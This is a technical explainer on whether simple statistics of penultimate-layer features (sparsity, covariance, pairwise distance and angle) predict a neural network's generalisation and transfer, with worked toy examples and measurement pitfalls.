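# Whether Simple Statistics of Penultimate-Layer Features Predict How Well a Neural Network Generalises

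## What are these statistics meant to predict?

A neural network classifier assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed list of classes. It has a stack of layers, each of which computes a new list of numbers from the previous one. The last layer produces one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the network's answer. The layer just before it, called the penultimate layer, produces a list of numbers that represents the input, known as its feature vector. A few simple statistics, which are quick to compute, can summarise the feature vectors of many inputs: the share of entries that are zero (sparsity), how strongly the entries vary together (covariance), and how far apart the vectors are in distance and in angle. Researchers have asked whether these statistics, computed on familiar data, predict how well the network will perform on new data or new classes.

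### Why the penultimate layer

ResNet-50, an image network that recurs throughout this literature, gives an idea of the sizes involved. Its last block outputs a grid of 7 by 7 positions with 2,048 numbers at each, and averaging over the grid leaves a feature vector of 2,048 entries. The usual training set is ImageNet, more than 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories, so the network must turn those 2,048 numbers into 1,000 scores. Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, write this last step as

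$$z = Wx + b,$$

where $x$ is the feature vector, $z$ the list of scores, $W$ a matrix with one row of weights per class, and $b$ one constant per class. Each score is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, which is what "linear readout" means. If the network separates cats from dogs at all, then a flat boundary in the space of feature vectors separates most cats from most dogs. How the vectors are spread out therefore bears directly on the decision.

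The earlier layers produce that arrangement. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, point out that a layer can't add information about the input, only pass it on or discard it. But a linear classifier can use more of that information at deeper layers. They fitted a separate linear classifier at each of 16 successive stages of a ResNet-50, and its error on held-out ImageNet images fell from 94% at the first stage to 31% at the last.

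Penultimate-layer features are more useful than the class scores when the classes change, because the scores keep only what bears on the old classes. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) compared the two layers in 16 ImageNet networks and found that the penultimate layer gave the better basis for learning new classes in nearly every case. Differences between training recipes also show up in the penultimate layer. When Kornblith and colleagues trained ResNet-50s with nine different loss functions (the loss is the quantity that training minimises), the networks' internal representations stayed similar through the first two thirds of the layers and diverged consistently only in the last third.

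### Four targets under one name

"Generalisation" covers at least four quantities here, and a statistic can track one of them and fail on another.

The simplest target is test accuracy on the source data, the share of held-out images from the same collection that the network classifies correctly. Another is the generalisation gap, which *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) defines as the error rate on the underlying data distribution minus the error rate on the training set. In practice, researchers use a test set to estimate the error rate on the underlying distribution. A network with a smaller gap can still have lower test accuracy. For example, a network with 88% training accuracy and 85% test accuracy has a gap of three points, compared with ten points for a network with 100% and 90%. When every network in a comparison fits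 its training data almost perfectly, the gap is almost equal to the test error, so the two targets are nearly equivalent.

Under corruption shift, the classes stay the same but the images are degraded by added noise or fog, changes in brightness, or compression. The network's output layer still applies, so we can measure the network's accuracy directly. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues, 2026) found that test accuracy on the source data was the best predictor in this setting, though it did not always work.

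Transfer to new classes is the hardest of the four. A network trained on aeroplanes, cats and dogs has no score for "tulip", so nobody can measure its accuracy on flowers until it has a new output layer. This layer is usually a linear probe.

### The linear probe, step by step

1. Freeze the network, so that none of its weights changes from here on.
2. Run every training image of the new dataset through it and keep the feature vector $h$.
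3. Train a new linear classifier, $\mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b)$, with one row of $W$ for each new class. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, and training pushes up the probability of the correct class.
4. Run the new dataset's test images through the frozen network and the new classifier. The share it gets right is the probe accuracy.

Alain and Bengio note that step 3 is a convex problem, so training cannot get stuck in a local minimum, and a poor result points to the features rather than bad luck in the optimisation. That holds only if the training runs long enough and uses sensible settings, which vary between groups. Chou and colleagues train each probe for 50 passes over the data and average three random seeds, while Kornblith and colleagues penalise large weights and tune the penalty on a separate set of images.

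A probe measures what a flat boundary can extract from features that nobody has adapted to the new task. The alternative is full fine-tuning, in which all the network's weights go on learning, and it can give a very different picture. Three of the nine ResNet-50 recipes that Kornblith and colleagues tested show how different, with Stanford Cars, a dataset of car models, as the new task:

| Training loss | ImageNet accuracy | Cars, linear probe | Cars, full fine-tuning |
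|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax cross-entropy (the standard) | 77.0% | 60.3% | 91.3% |
| Cosine softmax | 77.9% | 36.7% | 91.3% |
| Squared error | 77.2% | 15.3% | 91.4% |

The three networks' accuracies are within one point of each other on ImageNet but 45 points apart on the probe. That gap disappears after fine-tuning, so a statistic that predicts probe accuracy perfectly might be little use to someone who plans to retrain the whole network.

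### Why a cheap marker would help

Someone who chose among those three by ImageNet accuracy and used the features as they are would pick cosine softmax and lose about 24 points on cars. The same problem occurs with released models. Chou and colleagues took 20 architectures for which the PyTorch library offers two official sets of weights, and probed both sets on nine new datasets. The set with the higher source test accuracy did better in only 37% of the comparisons, below the 50% expected by chance.

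The obvious way to choose a model is to probe every candidate on the target task, but this takes labelled target images and computing time. Public repositories now hold hundreds of thousands of models, and Cai, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *ModelLens*, consider it infeasible at that scale to run the target data through each candidate even once. Research on transferability estimation looks for shortcuts. *How NOT to benchmark your SITE metric* (2025) describes the task as estimating which model in a collection would perform best after fine-tuning. But the field's well-known scores LEEP and LogME also need labelled target examples (*Good Rankings, Poor Choices?*, 2026).

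Sometimes there are no target data at all. A hospital may have to pick a chest X-ray model before it has collected any images of its own. Mahbub and Biswas (2026), in *STAMP*, go through the existing methods with this case in mind: those based on the model's confidence need unlabelled target images, and those based on agreement need several models evaluated together. Their own score uses source images only and takes about 12 seconds per model on one graphics processor. (They compute it from the output probabilities, so it is a cousin of the feature statistics and not one of them.)

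Chou and colleagues call any such quantity a marker, which they define as a function that takes a network and its source data and returns a single number meant to indicate later performance. Source test accuracy is also a marker by this definition. It is usually already available with the model, so a feature statistic is worth computing only where it predicts something that test accuracy does not.

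A marker computed from source data alone gives each network one number, so it ranks the networks the same way for every target, even though the true ranking varies. Among the nine losses that Kornblith and colleagues compared, standard softmax gave the best probe on cars, but label smoothing beat it by 92.9% to 92.0% on Oxford-IIIT Pets, a set of cat and dog breeds. No such marker could have ranked these two losses correctly on both datasets.

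### How to judge a marker

To test a marker, researchers always take a set of trained networks, compute the marker and the target for each, and measure how closely the two agree. They mostly use one of three correlation coefficients, all of which range from −1 to 1. Chou and colleagues use Pearson's $r$, which measures how closely the points fall on a straight line. Mahbub and Biswas use Spearman's coefficient, which is Pearson's $r$ computed on ranks, so any steadily rising curve scores 1. Jiang and colleagues use Kendall's $\tau$, which is the share of network pairs that the marker puts in the right order minus the share it puts in the wrong order. A strong negative correlation is as useful as a strong positive one if researchers know the sign beforehand. If the sign flips from one set of networks to the next, they can't use the marker to choose between networks.

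A marker with a high coefficient can still select a bad network. Suppose a marker orders ten networks perfectly except that it puts the worst one first. Of the 45 pairs, 36 are in the right order and 9 in the wrong one, so $\tau$ is 0.6, but anyone who follows the marker picks the worst network. For this reason *Good Rankings, Poor Choices?* measures the performance gap between the selected model and the best candidate. Since test accuracy is already available as a predictor, it also makes sense to check how much of a marker's correlation remains after controlling for it. Mahbub and Biswas do this for 27 ImageNet networks on five kinds of shifted images, and report partial correlations between 0.66 and 0.95.

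The results depend heavily on which networks are compared. Jiang and colleagues warn that if researchers vary only one or two training settings, a setting may affect both the marker and performance, making them correlate even if they are not otherwise linked. A setting can also change a marker greatly while hardly affecting performance. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, trained a ResNet-50 on small pictures of clothing and tracked its path norm, a measure of the size of the weights along all routes from input to output. Switching from one standard optimiser to another at the same learning rate reduced the path norm from about 100,000 to about 0.1 with the smallest training sets, while the test error barely changed. The path norm is calculated from weights rather than feature vectors, so this result does not show that sparsity or covariance has the same problem.

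### Two meanings of "across architectures"

Papers often report that a marker works "across architectures", an architecture being the layout of a network's layers. The phrase can mean two things. Take six networks, three of architecture A and three of architecture B, with invented numbers:

| Network | Marker | Transfer accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 2 | 60% |
| A2 | 3 | 65% |
| A3 | 4 | 70% |
| B1 | 6 | 50% |
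| B2 | 7 | 55% |
| B3 | 8 | 60% |

The correlation is 1 within architecture A and within architecture B. Over all six networks, however, $r$ is −0.48, and B3, which has the highest marker, transfers ten points worse than A3. The marker can therefore pick the best training run of a given architecture, but it is misleading for choosing between architectures.

Published correlations are often computed within a single architecture. In a conference poster, Chou and colleagues plot transfer accuracy against effective dimension, roughly the number of directions in which the feature vectors of one class spread out, and give a separate $r$ for each architecture: 0.90 for ResNet-18, 0.79 for VGG, 0.94 for MobileNet, 0.68 for EfficientNet-B0 and 0.95 for DenseNet-121. These values are good evidence that the relation recurs across architectures, but they don't show whether a VGG with a higher effective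 dimension than some ResNet will also transfer better.

The reversal in the invented table happens with real networks. Martin and Mahoney (2021), in *Post-mortem on a deep learning contest*, analysed about 150 image networks from a public competition on predicting generalisation, sorted into groups of equal depth. One of their metrics, Alpha, describes the shape of the distribution of eigenvalues of the weight matrices. Within every depth group, Alpha was lower in better networks, as theory predicts. But when they pooled the groups of the competition's second task, Alpha rose with test accuracy. Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox. Alpha, like the path norm, is a property of weights, but the paradox can also arise with statistics of features.

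Pooling different networks can also make a marker look more predictive than it is. Jiang and colleagues, who trained more than 10,000 networks while varying seven settings, considered a hypothetical measure that captures a network's depth exactly and guesses at random between networks of equal depth. On their networks it would reach a $\tau$ of 0.362 overall. When they varied only one setting at a time and averaged the results, it dropped to 0.11. A correlation over a mixed set of architectures may therefore reflect little more than differences in architecture, which the user already knew without computing any statistic.

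## How is each statistic computed, and what does it respond to?

All four statistics are computed from the same table of numbers. Each of its $M$ rows is the network's feature vector for one input, and each of its $N$ columns corresponds to one feature, so the entry $z_{ij}$ is the activation of feature $j$ on input $i$. For a ResNet-50 and the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, the table holds about 100 million numbers.

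The definitions below follow Chou and colleagues, who compute each statistic both over all inputs together and inside each class. A toy network with three features and four inputs is enough to show the arithmetic:

$$z_1=(2,0,0),\quad z_2=(0,2,0),\quad z_3=(2,2,0),\quad z_4=(0,0,1).$$

### Activation sparsity

Sparsity is the share of entries that are zero or nearly zero:

$$\text{sparsity}=\frac{1}{MN}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left(|z_{ij}|\le\varepsilon\right).$$

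The symbol $\mathbf{1}(\cdot)$ equals 1 when the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The threshold $\varepsilon$ keeps rounding noise from counting as activity, and Chou and colleagues set it to $10^{-6}$. In the toy example, 7 of the 12 entries are zero, so the sparsity is 7/12, or about 0.58. Zeros are common in real image networks because many use ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

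The formula in Chou and colleagues' paper gives the fraction of entries above the threshold, which is 5/12 here. This is activation density, but they interpret a higher value as more silent units, which would be sparsity. Density is one minus sparsity, so the sign of their correlations, but not the size, depends on which of the two they used.

A sparsity of 0 means that every feature responds to every input, and a value near 1 means that features rarely respond. Sparsity does not show where the zeros are. It is 0.5 if half the features never respond to anything, and also if each feature responds to half of the inputs. Features that never respond are useless to a classifier, but features that respond selectively may be very useful.

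Counting zeros also ignores the sizes of the other entries. In *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, Hurley and Rickard (2008) tested fifteen measures against six criteria, one of which is that shifting value from a large entry to a small one should lower sparsity. Such a shift turns (0, 1, 3, 5) into (0, 2, 3, 4), but the number of zeros stays at one. The Gini index, which economists use to measure wealth inequality, falls from 0.47 to 0.36, and it was the only measure to meet all six criteria. Researchers studying penultimate-layer features still mostly count zeros, probably because the result is easy to interpret.

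### Off-diagonal covariance

The covariance of two features measures whether they rise and fall together over the inputs. With $m_j$ for the mean of feature $j$,

$$\Sigma_{jk}=\frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{i=1}^{M}(z_{ij}-m_j)(z_{ik}-m_k).$$

These values form an $N\times N$ matrix, with the variance of each feature on the diagonal. The statistic is the average size of the entries off the diagonal:

$$\text{off-diagonal covariance}=\frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{j<k}|\Sigma_{jk}|.$$

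The three features in the example have means 1, 1 and 0.25. For features 1 and 2, the products of the deviations are −1, −1, 1 and 1, which add up to zero, so the covariance is zero. For features 1 and 3, the products are −0.25, 0.25, −0.25 and −0.75, which add up to −1, and dividing by $M-1=3$ gives a covariance of −1/3. The covariance of features 2 and 3 is also −1/3. The mean absolute covariance is therefore (0 + 1/3 + 1/3)/3, or 0.222.

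Some software divides by $M$ instead of $M-1$, which would give 0.167. Chou and colleagues do not state which divisor they use for this statistic, but with 10,000 images the two differ by only 0.01%.

A high value means that many features partly repeat one another. A low value can mean that the features vary independently or that they barely vary at all. Dividing each covariance by the standard deviations of its two features gives the correlation coefficient, which distinguishes these cases. It is 0 for features 1 and 2 and −0.58 for the other two pairs.

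### Mean pairwise distance

The next statistic is the average straight-line distance between the feature vectors of two different inputs:

$$\text{mean distance}=\frac{2}{M(M-1)}\sum_{i<j}\lVert z_i-z_j\rVert.$$

The four toy inputs form six pairs, at distances 2.83, 2, 2.24, 2, 2.24 and 3, with a mean of 2.38. A high mean indicates that the network spreads its inputs out. The distance is in the units of the activations, so whether 2.38 is large depends on the size of the activations. The mean also tends to grow with the number of features, because an additional feature cannot reduce the distance between two vectors. The difference in feature count alone therefore tends to give a ResNet-50, with 2,048 features, a higher mean than a ResNet-18, with 512.

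### Mean pairwise angle

The angle between two feature vectors depends on their directions and not their lengths:

$$\theta_{ij}=\arccos\frac{z_i\cdot z_j}{\lVert z_i\rVert\,\lVert z_j\rVert}.$$

The fraction is the cosine similarity, and the statistic is the average of $\theta_{ij}$ over all pairs of different inputs. In the example, the angle between $z_3$ and each of $z_1$ and $z_2$ is 45 degrees, and the other four pairs are perpendicular, so the mean angle is 75 degrees.

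An angle of 0 degrees means that two inputs activate the features in the same proportions, and an angle of 90 degrees corresponds to a cosine of zero. After a ReLU all entries are zero or positive, so no angle can exceed 90 degrees.

What counts as a wide angle depends on the number of features. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024) finds that the cosines between random vectors with no preferred direction vary widely in 16 dimensions and less as the dimension grows. *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings* (2024) shows that if the features have zero mean, equal variance and no correlation, the cosines average zero and have variance $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of features. The cosine of an 80-degree angle is therefore less than one standard deviation from zero with 16 features, but almost eight with 2,048.

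ReLU features have a positive mean, so the baseline angle between unrelated feature vectors is below 90 degrees. For example, if each feature were an independent draw from a standard normal distribution passed through a ReLU, the feature vectors of nearly every pair of inputs would be about 71 degrees apart in a layer with thousands of features (the cosine approaches $1/\pi$).

### Rescaling, shifting and rotating

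Multiplying every entry in the example by 10 keeps the zeros at zero and the directions the same, so angle does not change, and neither does sparsity if it counts exact zeros. Distances grow tenfold. Each covariance is an average of products of two activations, so it grows a hundredfold, to 22.2. If sparsity is measured with a fixed threshold, rescaling can change the count, as Hurley and Rickard point out. For example, an entry of $5\times10^{-7}$ falls below Chou and colleagues' threshold, but $5\times10^{-6}$ does not.

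Adding 5 to every entry of the original vectors gives (7, 5, 5), (5, 7, 5), (7, 7, 5) and (5, 5, 6). No zeros remain, so the sparsity falls from 0.58 to 0. The differences between vectors don't change, so the covariance and the distance stay the same. But the mean angle drops from 75 to about 12 degrees, because the added (5, 5, 5) now makes up most of each vector.

Finally, rotating the original vectors by 45 degrees in the plane of features 1 and 2 gives (1.41, −1.41, 0), (1.41, 1.41, 0), (2.83, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The rotation preserves distances and angles, but sparsity falls to 0.5 and covariance to 0.157 because both depend on the choice of axes. For any set of vectors, some rotation brings the off-diagonal covariance to exactly zero.

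| Statistic | Original value | All entries × 10 | 5 added to all entries | Rotation by 45° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparsity | 0.58 | unchanged | changes (0) | changes (0.50) |
| Off-diagonal covariance | 0.222 | × 100 (22.2) | unchanged | changes (0.157) |
| Mean distance | 2.38 | × 10 (23.8) | unchanged | unchanged |
| Mean angle | 75° | unchanged | changes (12°) | unchanged |

Each statistic changes under at least one of the three operations, but a linear classifier can compensate for all of them. If the features shrink by half, doubling the weights restores the old scores. Adjusting the constants $b$ cancels a shift, and rotating the rows of $W$ along with the features cancels a rotation. The best accuracy a linear probe could reach is the same in every column of the table, so no value of these statistics can by itself guarantee that the features are good or bad. When a statistic does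 predict transfer, it must be because the training settings that change it also change how the classes are arranged.

This argument has two limits. Trained networks do not rotate their features arbitrarily, because the ReLU acts on each feature separately and so gives the axes a meaning. A real probe also trains for a limited time at a fixed learning rate, or with a penalty on large weights, so the scale of the features can affect its accuracy.

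### Distance and variance

Some of the agreement in the table follows from algebra. Let $m$ be the average of all the feature vectors and $d_i=z_i-m$ the deviation of input $i$ from it. Then

$$\lVert z_i-z_j\rVert^2=\lVert d_i\rVert^2+\lVert d_j\rVert^2-2\,d_i\cdot d_j.$$

Add this up over all $M^2$ ordered pairs. Each of the first two terms contributes $M\sum_i\lVert d_i\rVert^2$, and the last one contributes nothing, because deviations from a mean add up to zero. The pairs of a vector with itself have distance zero, which leaves $M(M-1)$ pairs to average over:

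$$\text{mean squared distance}=\frac{2}{M-1}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\lVert d_i\rVert^2=2\,\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma).$$

The trace, $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)$, is the sum of the diagonal entries of the covariance matrix, which is the total variance of the features. It equals half the average squared distance between pairs of feature vectors. In the example, the squared distances average 35/6, or 5.83, and the variances 1.33, 1.33 and 0.25 add up to half of that. *Random forests with random projections of the output space* (2014) proves the version that divides by $M$ and averages over all ordered pairs. *Centroid Spectral Coupling* (Sepanj, Ghojogh and colleagues, 2026) uses the same version in a proof about its method for training without labels. It proves that if the training loss is low enough, the total variance must be above zero, so the vectors cannot all be identical. The proof does not guarantee that training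 will reach such a low loss.

Mean squared distance depends on the diagonal of the covariance matrix, and off-diagonal covariance depends on the other entries. The diagonal limits those entries, because the covariance of two features cannot be larger than the average of their variances. Off-diagonal covariance therefore cannot exceed $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)/N$, which is 0.97 in the example. A network that maps its inputs close together must have low off-diagonal covariance, whether or not its features repeat one another.

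The identity also shows how preprocessing can make the statistic uninformative. Many people standardise features before fitting a classifier, giving each one zero mean and unit variance. The total variance is then always $N$, so the mean squared distance is the same for every network of a given width. *Minimum-Distortion Embedding* (2021) shows that when the features are also uncorrelated, the sum of squared distances is a constant that depends only on the number of points and dimensions.

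### Angle and the average direction

For angles, first divide each feature vector by its length to get a unit vector $u_i$. The cosine of two inputs is then $u_i\cdot u_j$. Averaging over all ordered pairs, with each vector's pair with itself included, gives

$$\frac{1}{M^2}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}u_i\cdot u_j=\Big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i}u_i\Big)\cdot\Big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j}u_j\Big)=\lVert\bar u\rVert^2,$$

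where $\bar u$ is the average of the unit vectors. In the example $\bar u$ is (0.427, 0.427, 0.25), with a squared length of 0.427. Counting pairs gives the same answer: four self-pairs have cosine 1, four ordered pairs have cosine 0.707 and the rest have 0, which averages 0.427 over 16 pairs.

Published formulas differ on whether to include self-pairs. *The Shape of Learning* (2023) leaves them out, while *Why Mean Pooling Works* (Hara, Kurita and colleagues, 2026) includes them when measuring how tightly a text's vectors cluster. Leaving them out lowers the toy average from 0.427 to 0.236. The gap shrinks in proportion to $1/M$, so it matters for a class with five images but not for a test set of 10,000.

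The mean cosine thus depends only on how strongly the vectors lean in one common direction. Papers disagree about what it measures. *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (2026) follows a common reading, in which low values indicate well-separated vectors and high values indicate vectors squeezed into a narrow cone. *IsoScore* (2021) objects that the result reflects the mean of the data, however the points are spread around it. *Stable Anisotropic Regularization* (2023) makes the same objection, noting that the average cosine approaches 1 when the mean lies far from the origin and is 0 for data with zero mean, whatever their shape. For example, a cigar-shaped cloud and a round one both have an average cosine near zero if they are centred at the origin. The shift by 5 shows the same dependence on the mean, since it raised the length of the mean vector from 1.4 to 10 and the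 angle shrank sharply, although the spread around the mean did not change.

The objection is mathematically correct, so a small mean angle does not prove that the features lack variety. The angle could still be useful as a marker, because a strong common direction is a real property of a network's features and might be related to performance.

Subtracting the mean first does not make the mean cosine informative. *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (2026) proves that if $K$ vectors have equal lengths after centring, their mean cosine is exactly $-1/(K-1)$, however they are arranged. The centred vectors add up to zero, so the squared length of their sum is zero, and expanding that square fixes the average inner product. The four toy vectors have nearly equal lengths after centring, and their mean cosine is −0.33, as predicted. For 10,000 vectors it would be −0.0001. The paper also withdraws a piece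 of evidence from an earlier report by the same authors, which treated a mean cosine close to this value as a sign of learned structure. It recommends measuring how much the individual cosines vary instead.

### How far the four overlap

If all feature vectors have the same length $\rho$, distance and angle are two forms of one measurement, because

$$\lVert z_i-z_j\rVert^2=2\rho^2(1-\cos\theta_{ij}).$$

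Some networks produce feature vectors of nearly equal length. Layer normalisation, a step in most language models, rescales each vector to a standard spread of values. Hara and colleagues show that the lengths are exactly equal if the adjustable constants in this step are the same for every feature, as they usually are at the start of training. They then derive the total variance from the mean cosine alone. If a study finds that both distance and angle are predictive in such a network, the two results are a single finding.

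Angles also overlap with covariance. Sepanj and colleagues use an identity that relates products between inputs to products between features. For unit vectors, the mean squared cosine over all ordered pairs equals the sum of the squared entries of the matrix $\frac{1}{M}\sum_i u_iu_i^{\top}$, which is a covariance matrix computed without subtracting the mean. Both sides equal 0.375 in the example. The inverse, 2.67, is the matrix's participation ratio, which indicates how many of the three directions the vectors effectively use.

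Distance, angle and covariance are therefore overlapping summaries of the features' first and second moments, meaning their averages and the averages of their products. For angles, these are the moments of the features scaled to unit length. The relationship is approximate because the identities apply to squared distances and cosines, while the statistics average the distances and angles themselves. The difference is small in the toy example, where the root-mean-square distance is 2.42 and the mean distance is 2.38, while the mean cosine corresponds to 76.4 degrees and the mean angle is 75 degrees.

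Sparsity is the only one of the four statistics that cannot be computed from the mean and covariance of the features. For example, suppose a single feature is measured on ten inputs. If it is 0 on five inputs and 2 on the other five, its mean and variance are both 1 and its sparsity is 0.5. If it is 0.5 on eight inputs and 3 on the other two, its mean and variance are still 1, but its sparsity is 0. Sparsity can therefore carry information that the other three statistics lack, though this example doesn't show whether that information is related to generalisation.

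### Computing cost

The statistics differ in how the amount of computation they require grows with the number of inputs $M$ and features $N$. The figures below are for 10,000 images and 2,048 features, with each pair counted once.

| Quantity | Growth | Approximate operations |
|---|---|---|
| Sparsity | $MN$ | 20 million |
| Off-diagonal covariance | $MN^2$ | 21 billion |
| Mean distance or mean angle, all pairs | $M^2N$ | 100 billion |
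| Mean squared distance or mean cosine, by the identities | $MN$ | 20 million |

All of this takes far less computation than extracting the features. A ResNet-50 needs about 4 billion multiplications per image, or 40 trillion for 10,000 images, which is 400 times as many as the most computationally demanding row requires. The number of pairs becomes a problem only for much larger collections, such as the 1.2 million training images of ImageNet, which form about 720 billion pairs. Using only pairs within the same class divides the number by roughly $P$ when there are $P$ classes of equal size.

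The identities remove the need to compare individual pairs. *Characterizing and Measuring Linguistic Dataset Drift* (2023) uses the one for cosines to compare new texts with an entire training set, storing a single average vector instead of one per training example. The mean distance and the mean angle have no exact shortcut of this kind, because the square root and the arccosine must be applied to each pair separately. Researchers usually sample pairs at random instead. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) uses 10,000 pairs to estimate a mean cosine, and *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* uses 1,000. If the angles have a standard deviation of 10 degrees, 10,000 random pairs estimate their mean to within about 0.1 degrees.

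A program can compute a feature's variance in one pass over the data as the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean. When the feature's mean is large compared with its spread, these two numbers are nearly equal, and the rounding error in their difference can be larger than the variance. Subtracting the mean from every entry first avoids the problem but requires a second pass.

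## Which measurement choices can change the result?

The definitions leave several decisions open, such as which entries count as zero, whether to read the features before or after pooling, and how many inputs to use. Two groups can therefore get very different numbers from the same network. Published measurements show how large some of these effects are, and a calculation on idealised features gives a rough estimate for others.

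### Sign and threshold of sparsity

The formula and the text in Chou and colleagues' paper are inconsistent about whether the measure is density or sparsity, so the sign of the reported correlations is uncertain. A reader who assumes the wrong one will prefer the networks predicted to generalise worst.

A name that states what the statistic counts, such as "share of zero entries", avoids the problem. Publishing the statistic's value for a small example also avoids it. The toy table of four inputs, for instance, gives 0.58 for the share of zeros and 0.42 for the share of non-zeros. Chou and colleagues have released their code, so running it on such a table would show which convention they used for their correlations.

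The threshold $\varepsilon$ hardly matters when the zeros are exact, but it determines the result when they are not. If the features follow a standard normal distribution, fewer than one entry in a million counts as zero at a threshold of $10^{-6}$, compared with 0.8% at 0.01 and 8% at 0.1.

### Activation function

Many newer networks replace ReLU with smoother functions that give small negative values instead of exact zeros for negative inputs. SiLU multiplies its input $x$ by the logistic function $1/(1+e^{-x})$, and GELU multiplies it by the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$. For a negative input, GELU's output is within $10^{-6}$ of zero only if the input is below about −5 or very close to zero. For SiLU, the input must be below about −17 or very close to zero.

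Two measures of sparsity need no threshold. The Hoyer measure of a feature vector $z$ with $N$ entries is

$$\text{Hoyer}(z)=\frac{\sqrt N-\sum_j|z_j|\,/\,\lVert z\rVert}{\sqrt N-1}.$$

It is 0 when all entries have the same size and 1 when only one entry differs from zero. The other measure is top-$k$ energy, which Jin, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation*, use alongside the Hoyer measure to study language models. It is the share of the vector's squared length that lies in its largest $k$% of entries:

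$$S_k(z)=\frac{\sum_{j\in T_k}z_j^2}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}z_j^2},$$

where $T_k$ is the set of those entries. Multiplying the whole vector by a constant changes neither measure.

The table compares ReLU and GELU on the same inputs, 2,048 independent draws from a standard normal distribution.

| Measure | ReLU | GELU |
|---|---|---|
| Share of entries within $10^{-6}$ of zero | 0.50 | 0.000002 |
| Hoyer | 0.45 | 0.40 |
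| Top-10% energy | 0.65 | 0.71 |

The fraction of activations that are zero is none for the GELU layer and half for the ReLU layer. Each of the other two sparsity measures gives similar values for the two layers, but they rank the layers in opposite orders, so both measures are worth reporting.

The number of exact zeros in the features depends partly on the activation function, which affects existing comparisons. Chou and colleagues' experiments include EfficientNet-B0, whose standard design uses SiLU, which rarely outputs an exact zero, while ResNet and VGG use ReLU, which outputs zero for every negative input. Vision transformers and most language models apply layer normalisation just before the output layer, which leaves almost no exact zeros whatever the activation function.

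### Average pooling

After a ReLU no value is negative, so when a ResNet-50 averages a feature over its 7 by 7 grid, the result is zero only if all 49 positions are zero. If each position is zero with independent probability 0.9, the probability that all of them are is

$$0.9^{49}\approx 0.006.$$

A grid that is 90% zeros thus becomes a feature vector with almost no zeros. In real images, neighbouring positions tend to be zero together, which raises the proportion of zeros in the vector. That proportion can reach at most 90%, when every feature is either zero at all positions or non-zero at all positions.

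Kornblith and colleagues measured sparsity before and after pooling. In all their ResNet-50s, the share of non-zero activations fell with depth and was lowest at the last convolutional layer, just before pooling. After pooling, 92.8% of the entries were non-zero in networks trained with the standard softmax loss, compared with under 25% for some other losses. If the positions were independent and all features equally active, the 92.8% figure would imply about 95% zeros before pooling.

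Grid size also varies between architectures. For images of 32 by 32 pixels, a ResNet adapted in the usual way averages over 4 by 4 positions, which gives a sparsity of $0.9^{16} \approx 0.19$. In the VGG networks, Chou and colleagues read the features at a layer that, in the standard layout, takes the maximum over 2 by 2 positions, which gives $0.9^4 \approx 0.66$. Equally sparse grids can therefore give sparsities from 0.006 to 0.66, so a comparison between architectures may mostly reflect their pooling.

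Pooling changes distances and angles too. Averaging 49 independent positions keeps each feature's mean but divides its variance by 49, so distances shrink by a factor of seven. The mean that the vectors share then makes up more of each vector, so the unrelated ReLU vectors that were 71 degrees apart in the previous section would be only about 17 degrees apart after pooling.

### Centring and a few very large features

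Chou and colleagues compute angles on the raw vectors and subtract the mean only for statistics that require it, such as covariance. The mean angle therefore depends on the vectors' common direction, and in some networks one or two features account for nearly all of that direction.

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, showed this for language models by splitting the cosine of two vectors $u$ and $v$ into one term per feature:

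$$\cos(u,v)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{u_iv_i}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}.$$

They averaged each term over 500,000 random pairs of tokens (words or pieces of words) from Wikipedia, in four models with 768 features per layer. In two late layers of one of them, XLNet, a single feature contributed more than 99% of the mean cosine. In XLNet's final layer, the feature that contributed most had an average activation of 180, while the others averaged −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77. That feature would therefore account for nearly 99% of a typical vector's squared length, so top-$k$ energy would also be close to 1 for almost every input.

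A feature that is large but constant would raise all cosines without much changing how pairs rank by similarity. To test for this, Timkey and van Schijndel removed the dominant features and compared the new cosines with the originals. In the eleventh layer of BERT, the cosines without the top feature explained less than 5% of the variance in the originals. In the last layer of GPT-2, they explained 82% without the top feature and 23% without the top three. But when they set individual features to zero, the features that dominated the cosine did not have a similarly outsized effect on the models' predictions. Cosines in these layers therefore depend mostly on a few features that matter much less to the model's output.

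*Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) proposes checking what share of the total variance lies in the feature with the largest variance. In GPT-2 this share is 41%, and two random sentences have a mean cosine of 0.996, an angle of about 5 degrees. That feature also accounts for 41% of the mean squared distance between sentences, because each feature contributes twice its variance to that distance. Across 19 text encoders, the share had a rank correlation of 0.86 with how much the best alternative measure outperformed cosine at measuring sentence similarity.

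One common remedy for concentrated variance is to remove the directions with the most variance, but this doesn't help every encoder. When Parupudi removed the top ten directions, the mean rank correlation between cosine similarity and the correct similarity scores rose from 0.324 to 0.417 in the nine encoders with concentrated variance. It fell by 0.014 in the other ten encoders because their leading directions carried useful information.

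Timkey and van Schijndel recommend standardising each feature to zero mean and unit variance, after which cosines agreed better with human judgements of word similarity. This works well for comparing individual pairs, but it is a poor choice for a marker based on the average pair because it removes nearly all differences between networks of the same width, as the identities in the previous section imply. It is better to report the raw statistic with the largest feature's share of the variance, then recompute the statistic without that feature. Both studies looked at text models, but the check needs only each feature's variance, so it is just as easy for image networks.

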